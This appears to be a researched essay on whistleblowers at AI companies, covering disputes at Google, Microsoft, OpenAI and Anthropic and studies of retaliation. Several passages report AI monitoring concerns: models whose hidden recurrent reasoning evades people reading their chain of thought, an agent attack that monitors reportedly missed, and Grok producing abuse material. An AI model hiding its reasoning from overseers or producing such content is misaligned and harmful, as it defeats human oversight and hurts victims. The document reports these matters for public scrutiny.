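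Google refused to publish the rebuttal in March 2022. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board, and Google fired him that month. His complaint dates the dismissal to 23 May, which must be a mistake, because he sued on 6 May. Google said only that he had been "terminated with cause", according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Goldie accused him of harassing her and her fellow lead researcher, Azalia Mirhoseini, for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied the accusation, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*.

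Many dismissed whistleblowers have to prove that their employer's stated reason was a pretext. Chatterjee had an unusual advantage because Google had cited his accusation of fraud, in a written warning, as a reason for disciplining him. The case would therefore have depended largely on whether he had reasonable grounds for the accusation, as California law requires. In July 2023 a judge tentatively allowed his retaliation and wrongful termination claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He and Google settled in May 2024, so no jury decided whether his belief was reasonable or why Google had fired him.

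#### The authors' defence and the later tests

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean defended their work in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They wrote that *Stronger Baselines* had not met Google's bar for publication. Dean had said the same of Gebru's paper. They also quoted a Google investigator's record that Chatterjee had suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee denies saying this. The complaint contains a good deal of evidence for unfair comparisons, so whether he had evidence may depend on whether that means proof of errors or proof of intent.

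The best argument for AlphaChip is that Google has used it in several generations of its own AI chips. This is good evidence that it works, because accepting inferior layouts to protect the paper's reputation, as critics have suggested Google might, would be expensive. But it doesn't show that a commercial tool would have done worse, which is the claim Chatterjee disputed.

*Nature* also investigated the paper and did not retract it. It attached a warning in 2023 that critics had questioned the performance claims, then removed the warning in September 2024 and published an addendum with more detail about the method. In the meantime, it retracted an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng, a chip-design professor at the University of California, San Diego, after new information about the methods changed his assessment.

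Kahng and his colleagues have since tested the system themselves. Goldie and her co-authors objected that the first test departed from the method in the *Nature* paper because it left out pre-training, in which the system is first trained on other designs, and used too little computing power. Kahng's group responded in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025), training AlphaChip both from scratch and from the pre-trained version that Google had released. Simulated annealing still did better on a design with 532 large components, in a fraction of the time. As of November 2025, the group knew of no published case in which anyone else had reproduced the *Nature* results.

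That supports Chatterjee on the main technical question, though not on fraud. Google can still reply that AlphaChip does better on Google's own chips, which resemble the designs it was trained on. Outsiders can't check this because Google owned four of the five designs in the *Nature* results. Public test designs would avoid this problem, and researchers in the field routinely use them to compare methods, but by 2025 neither Google nor AlphaChip's developers had published a direct comparison on a modern set.

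## Staff who disputed safety at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2024, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, objected to Copilot Designer, an app that generated pictures from written requests using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He didn't work on the app but had been testing it in his spare time. He told CNBC that the request "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women, and that "pro-choice" produced demons and mutated infants. Anyone with a phone could check these claims at the time.

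Jones reported the problem inside Microsoft in December 2023, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He says he heard nothing back, so he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did. He then wrote to US senators and, in March 2024, to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the app until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating it as suitable for everyone.

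OpenAI said it had investigated Jones's report and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft thanked him for his testing and said it dealt with employees' concerns under its own policies. It kept the app on the market, but within days of CNBC's story it blocked several of the requests he had used as examples. He had spent three months reporting internally without getting them blocked. Jones still worked at Microsoft when he went public, but he had described only what any user could see, so the company would have found it hard to accuse him of leaking.

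### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner complained about OpenAI's internal security, which outsiders could not check. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It was not clear at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

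Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and research secrets. After a security incident he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a warning. The alleged leak was of a planning document about future safety measures. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive, which he says was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

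He also says OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. OpenAI later contradicted this, saying that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. No record of the conversation is public. He may well have broken a rule by sharing the document. But if he has reported the conversation accurately, OpenAI punished him more severely because he had gone to the board, which is supposed to hear such complaints.

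Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, when Sutskever also left. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024) reports. He also said his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised 20% of its existing computing resources to the team's goal, according to Fortune (2024).

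Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. By then OpenAI had dismantled the team. Later that month it announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Leike joined Anthropic to do similar research.

In July a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the 20% pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Altman replied in August that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety across the company. That promise is easier to keep, because OpenAI can count safety work unrelated to controlling superhuman systems. Leike's complaint about computing power is unusual among these disputes because OpenAI's usage records could settle it, but the company has not published them.

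In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the product as "adult mode", a setting that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies.

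Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for a stronger federal whistleblower law, treat the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. The timing is consistent with either retaliation or a colleague's complaint that happened to arrive in the same weeks. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against managers who had not opposed a launch.

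### Balesni, Korbak and Wang

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. More is known about this case because the researchers and the company have both published statements. The newspaper's later account of the investigation, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, adds interviews.

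The three had worked on monitorability, or how well people can monitor an AI model. Reasoning models, which OpenAI has offered since late 2024, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor models by reading these steps. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

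A change in design could remove a model's written reasoning. Instead of writing down each step, a model can pass its internal numbers back through the same parts of its network several times. This lets it reason for longer but leaves less for people to read. Researchers call this hidden reasoning "neuralese". It may make a model more capable, so each company has a reason to adopt it even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

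In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he sent him a version without company secrets.

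Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt also took part in the inquiry. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt messaged each other through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages after a set time.

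#### The leak investigation

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody could monitor.

On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about Astra, asking how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight. The letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) cites a post by Korbak on X as its source for OpenAI's admission that Astra was "less monitorable". OpenAI had disclosed this weakness at the launch, so Korbak had not leaked anything, but a senator was now using his post against his employer.

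Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out.

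The three gave different accounts of the reasons they heard, and none of them says that OpenAI put its reasons in writing.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt |
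| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders also cited their disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal but had other reasons too. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the email, but Wang says she didn't share its contents.

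Greenblatt denies having given The Information anything confidential. All three researchers deny ever having shared confidential OpenAI information with anyone outside the company.

#### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

After a week of silence, the researchers published a letter on 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They believed they had followed the working norms at the time.

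The researchers used most of the letter to ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and keep its safety staff in open dialogue with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The researchers were blunter on X, where Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

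OpenAI had already said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's fullest answer in a note on 9 October, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but did not identify the breach. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ.

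A company can have good reasons to keep such details private, such as protecting a colleague, a trade secret or the former employees themselves. But an accusation without details is almost impossible to answer. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the researchers what the further breach was. Balesni publicly invited the company to put any specific concern to them in writing and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". Wang complained that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the researchers.

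#### What is agreed and what is disputed

OpenAI and the researchers barely disagree about AI safety. The company accepts that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. It also accepts that the three had raised concerns, and says it championed their voices. Neither side denies that the investigation followed a leak, that some of the researchers used disappearing messages, or that Wang had access to an executive's email.

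They disagree about whether confidential information left the company, whether OpenAI had authorised the conversations with Greenblatt, and why it chose dismissal. Both sides could be sincere in their disagreement about the information. Balesni says he removed the company's secrets from his proposal before he sent it, but an author might think a sentence harmless when a security team considers it sensitive. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI had disagreed similarly about a line in his planning document.

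Some of the evidence that critics find most telling is weaker than it looks. All three researchers were prominent advocates of safety, but OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt, and the employees most likely to be in touch with him shared his concerns. An honest investigation that began with his contacts could therefore have reached the same people. Wang also wrote that "we were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The earlier cases give her some support, but OpenAI disputes them too, and journalists seldom report the dismissal of someone who had never raised a concern.

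OpenAI had tolerated very harsh criticism from these employees, a fact its critics tend to overlook. Korbak had written on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written, as an OpenAI employee, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A company that tolerates such criticism may still be less patient with employees who help outsiders examine it or who try to restrict the design of its next model.

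#### What would show pretext

Comparisons with other staff would probably be the best evidence. If some of the other people OpenAI's investigators questioned had also used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the company would have to explain the difference. Korbak says people in Silicon Valley regard such messages as a basic security practice, which OpenAI could check by asking how many of its managers use them. Likewise, if other employees had opened emails by mistake, reported it and suffered no consequences, the reason Wang was given would look like an excuse.

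Documents could settle the dispute over Balesni's proposal. OpenAI could compare the version he sent to Greenblatt with the internal one and with any authorisation he received. If the external version described an unreleased design, OpenAI's case would be much stronger. If it contained nothing secret and he had written permission, the company would need another reason for dismissing him.

The decision-makers' messages would also matter, especially any that mentioned the researchers' views on monitorability, METR's access or Blumenthal's letter. American courts often treat an employer's changing explanations as a sign of pretext, so lawyers would compare what OpenAI told each researcher in the exit meeting with what it has said since. The company could respond with an investigation report, dated before the dismissals, that describes the "further breach" and shows that people unconnected with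 the monitorability dispute found it.

The loss of the Signal messages hurt both sides, because the messages could have proved a leak or ruled one out. Signal deletes disappearing messages from both phones. OpenAI can reasonably say that employees who handle its secrets should not leave it unable to check what they told outsiders, but the missing messages don't show that anyone leaked anything.

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by early December 2026, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, so some of these records might become public through that case.

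One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside assessors, especially METR. This has not happened. METR was among the four assessors that OpenAI signed in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised. It will run two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

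thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter costs it nothing, since no company would say that it opposed open dialogue or monitorability. He regards clear and good rules on contact with outside safety groups as an early test of whether OpenAI means it. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Without such rules they can't know whether their next conversation with an assessor could get them dismissed.

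#### Questions from Congress

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and asked "What are they hiding?", according to Common Dreams. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

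The lawmakers call the three "apparent whistleblowers" who were fired "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group". This description doesn't fit either side's account very well. OpenAI says the misconduct went further, while the researchers say they shared nothing confidential and stayed within their mandate. If the researchers are right, they were reporting concerns inside the company and doing authorised work with an assessor. They could still count as whistleblowers, because internal reports count.

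The same letter, citing the New York Times, also says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had already written to OpenAI about the attack, and the lawmakers say the company's reply of 31 August did not mention these warnings.

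Around the time of the October letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The test was easy because the developers knew what had happened, but it suggests that the two employees had been right about the value of better monitoring. No answer from OpenAI to the 11 sets of questions appears to be public. The signatories were in the minority party and could not compel one.

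### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had spent three years on pretraining research. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he said that they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He called for AI companies to coordinate and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

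Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its efforts sincere, but had come to believe no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He feared things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The Greek news site Reporter.gr summarises the interview in *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of 'uncontrolled' AI").

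Anthropic made no immediate comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply makes it difficult to dismiss Coxon as a lone pessimist. It also supports one of Coxon's few claims that outsiders can check, that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone.

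It is much harder to establish whether those people are right. Someone with access to Astra can test Korbak's concern about the model. Coxon made a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, and no document in Anthropic's files could prove or refute it. His years inside two companies make him a good witness to what his colleagues say and how competition affects their decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

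Workers who resign decide when to speak and can state their reasons first. The employer can't respond by firing them and has less opportunity to attack their conduct. But they also give up any influence inside the company and can't report on what happens there afterward. In August 2026, Balesni was still trying to change OpenAI's design choices from the inside, with access to its chief scientist and a board member. Coxon reached a far larger audience but could no longer try to change Anthropic's decisions from within.

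### The petition to pace frontier development

Staff can speak publicly without leaving by signing a petition. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The aim was to give safety and security measures time to catch up. Balesni, Korbak and Wang wrote in their October letter that Wang had coined the term "pacing".

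*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories, some of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made on 28 July. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Wang later counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. That would imply a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, so the estimate depends heavily on which employees she counted. The three researchers said in October that nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

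The protest is an odd one because the names near the top of the list include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; and the chief scientist of Meta AI. These people could slow their own companies' work, but they were asking the government to help slow everyone's. This is consistent if they believe that a company that slows down alone will be overtaken, but it also lets them support caution without giving anything up.

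It would be hard to argue that OpenAI fired Wang just for signing a statement that its chief scientist had also signed. But 267 people on the July list, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have only wanted to avoid publicity, while others may have doubted that signing was as safe for a junior engineer as for a chief scientist.

### What executives and lawmakers did next

The main proposals in Congress were already under way before Coxon resigned. On 23 July members of both parties introduced the Frontier Act, under which developers would face audits and the government could restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would make companies maintain ways to shut their systems down. On 3 September Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to ban superintelligent AI, according to WLRN's *With doomsday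 AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

On 9 September, Blumenthal sent his letter, two House members announced a bill on rogue AI agents, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Coxon's thread was about a day old by then and is unlikely to have caused any of these, because politicians and companies rarely prepare such things overnight.

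Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. The essay used the petition's vocabulary, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with it. The resignation may have affected the timing by making silence awkward, but Amodei already supported pacing and had signed the petition in July. The Hugging Face attack probably influenced all of these events. Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the attack had shocked him days before he resigned, and the bill on rogue agents also cites the attack.

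Others resisted AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush it. A day later, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and questioned why an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. The House had only that week left before breaking until after the midterm elections. At the end of the month, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the companies instead of a law.

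The companies' actions are harder to trace to anyone speaking out. According to the October letter from House Democrats, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers wanted it to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed. In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman endorsed the idea.

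Pachocki's plan resembles what Balesni had been advocating inside OpenAI in August. Under both, competitors would hold back together for the sake of monitoring. Pachocki was in the internal channel where Balesni shared Greenblatt's proposal, but Pachocki had also voiced similar worries in September. The plan came a week after California sued OpenAI, which gave the company another reason to look cautious.

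## What happens to those who speak and to their institutions

The AI cases are too few, and mostly too recent, to show how employers usually treat whistleblowers. Better figures come from other industries, where researchers have traced what happened to people who reported fraud.

### Evidence from other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It excludes frauds that the companies' own governance brought to light, leaving 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a company's shares fall, exposed 14.5%, journalists 13% and auditors 10.5%.

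In 37% of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower hid their identity. Among the 17 employees whose names came out, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. The sample is small, and some of the dismissals may have come before the disclosures. Dyck and colleagues found wrongful dismissal suits in 29% of the named cases, but could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee had spoken out in revenge for being fired.

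In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) started with more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of what the government recovers. They compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Over the next ten years, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. However, a whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover the larger loss for 21 years. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal records.

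These results are milder than the 82% suggests, but Dey and colleagues measured income crudely, using the median for the neighbourhood where each person lived. Someone who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would show no loss. The expected reward is also an average, and a whistleblower whose case fails gets nothing. Few AI engineers with a safety concern could count on such a reward, because the law covers fraud against the government.

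In the lawsuits, more than a third of the whistleblowers said their employer had fired them, about 16% reported harassment, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. People suing a company have a reason to describe its conduct harshly, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower.

Dey and colleagues could reconstruct the careers of 89 of the whistleblowers from a professional networking site. These whistleblowers found new work within about a year on average. The next job was equivalent or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. More than a third changed industry. These figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers fare, since someone who never worked again has little reason to keep a profile up to date.

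Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They concluded that the context in which someone reports may predict retaliation better than the person's characteristics or the kind of wrongdoing. If so, two engineers with the same complaint could fare very differently at different companies, and an average for all whistleblowers would be a poor guide for either.

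### The selection problem

Surveys of ordinary workers find much less retaliation. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, 45% of US workers said they had observed wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it, according to the CFA Institute. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation.

Part of the gap between 22% and 82% probably comes from how cases become public. An employee whose manager listens and fixes the problem has no reason to call a journalist or hire a lawyer, while one whose employer fires them has plenty. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and their employers punish 220 of them, the survey's rate. Suppose also that 22 of the punished cases become public, but only 5 of the other 780. The punished share among the known cases is then:

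22 / (22 + 5) ≈ 81%

So a true punishment rate of 22% can produce almost the same figure as the one from Dyck and colleagues, but only if a punished employee's case is about 16 times as likely to become public as an unpunished one's (10% against 0.64%). These publicity rates are invented, and selection may not explain the whole gap. The survey includes complaints about a colleague's expenses as well as complaints about false accounts, and executives have more reason to punish someone who exposes a large fraud.

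Anonymity has a similar effect. Dyck and colleagues could trace the consequences only for the 17 employees whose names were known. About 14 of them suffered, or 82%. If none of the ten anonymous whistleblowers suffered, the share for all 27 falls to 52%.

Dyck and colleagues argue that the observed harm to whistleblowers understates the risk of speaking, because employees who expect severe punishment stay silent and those who speak tend to have less to lose or more to gain. Both arguments can be right, because they are about different groups. Known cases exaggerate how often employers punish people who report, but may understate what would happen to a typical employee who reported the same thing.

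Most internal reports never reach outsiders. NAVEX (2025), a company that sells reporting systems, found a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in both 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a company with 3,000 staff would receive about 47 a year. Most would probably concern ordinary workplace matters, but even if one in ten concerned safety, journalists would hear about only a small part of those safety reports.

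Comparing AI companies by their number of known whistleblowers is risky. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their staff may have had nothing to report, the companies may have handled reports well, or people may have been too frightened to speak. OpenAI's many public disputes are partly evidence that its staff were willing to disagree in public.

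### What surveys of AI staff show

A good anonymous survey could reach the people who never spoke, but nobody appears to have published one for frontier developers.

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, cite an anonymous survey in which AI employees did not know of channels for reporting concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. One employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement, although several laws override such agreements. These answers show that some staff have these fears, but Wilson and colleagues give no percentages or number of respondents with this finding, and left the full results to OAISIS, an organisation that supports AI insiders. OAISIS was also one of the organisations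 behind the paper, which argues for a federal whistleblower law.

In June 2026 AIWI was still collecting answers to a more careful survey, which it developed with Coventry University and the university's ethics board approved. The survey is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and its questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they know. Because respondents are anonymous, AIWI checks that they are genuine by controlling where it recruits them and by asking about trivial details that only an insider would know. AIWI's description of the survey does not name a funder. The results may not represent all staff, because those with a grievance are more likely to volunteer and frightened staff may not trust any promise of anonymity.

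Companies could run such a survey more easily, but their staff might trust it less. According to Transformer, at least one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal legal demand to stop, after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

Even a representative survey would be better at measuring fear than at predicting who would speak up. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that the characteristics of people, workplaces and the wrongdoing itself were more strongly related to whether people said they would report it than to whether they actually did.

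### Later careers of AI staff

Several of the best-known dissenters have done well since leaving. Chatterjee is the only person in this table known to have sued.

| Person | Later work | Litigation and money |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 | No lawsuit known |
| Margaret Mitchell | Joined Hugging Face in 2021 | No lawsuit known |
| Blake Lemoine | Joined the AI start-up MIMIO.ai | No lawsuit known |
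| Satrajit Chatterjee | Unclear | Lost pay after a written warning; sued Google and settled in 2024 |
| Shane Jones | Stayed at Microsoft | No loss known |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Founded the investment firm Situational Awareness | No lawsuit known |
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic | No lawsuit known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Founded the AI Futures Project | Risked his vested equity, which OpenAI then promised not to cancel |
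| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang | Unclear in early December 2026 | No lawsuit known |
| Jacob Coxon | Unclear in early December 2026 | No lawsuit known |

Strong demand for AI researchers explains much of this. In 2025 Meta reportedly hired people from OpenAI on nine-figure pay packages (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). Safety leaders who left OpenAI without a public fight also found new jobs easily. John Schulman went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab, which also hired Lilian Weng (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The table therefore shows that employers want these people's skills, but not that employers welcome dissent.

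A researcher can also lose the work that mattered to them while keeping a good income. Few companies train frontier models, so someone whom those companies distrust may no longer be able to study an unreleased one. Outside assessors offer a way to return to some of that work. One of them, METR, has hired Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators suspected of passing on a leak, according to the Hindustan Times. He denies it.

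Demand for their skills helps people much less when they are easier to replace. Dey and colleagues found that the financial losses in their sample fell mainly on rank-and-file employees. AIWI has collected the stories of six named technology whistleblowers, including Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

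Data workers, who label examples and rate models' answers, are probably in a weaker position still. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former xAI annotators reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. AIWI lists this among 16 disclosures that insiders made anonymously through journalists. Other xAI workers objected to a project that used recordings of their faces and conversations to train Grok, and to consent forms that gave the company "perpetual" rights to the data. A famous researcher can found a new organisation after being dismissed, but an annotator who gives their name may gain only a reputation for causing trouble. A company can also drop a contractor without a formal dismissal by not renewing the contract.

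For foreign staff, the main problem may be how little time they have to find a new job. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The whistleblowers in the False Claims Act study took about a year on average to find new work. An AI researcher would usually find work faster, but might not want their family's right to stay to depend on it.

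### Effects on companies

AIWI reports that all six of its named cases led to some change at the company. This rate has the same weakness as the 82% figure. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, and people are more likely to remember a disclosure that led to change than one the company ignored. AIWI also campaigns for whistleblowers and did not ask the companies for their accounts.

The evidence that a disclosure caused a change is strongest when a company reverses a specific policy soon afterward. OpenAI withdrew its long-standing threat to cancel vested equity within days of Kelsey Piper's first story, and another cause for the timing is hard to think of. The evidence is nearly as strong for Microsoft, which blocked some of Jones's example requests days after CNBC's story.

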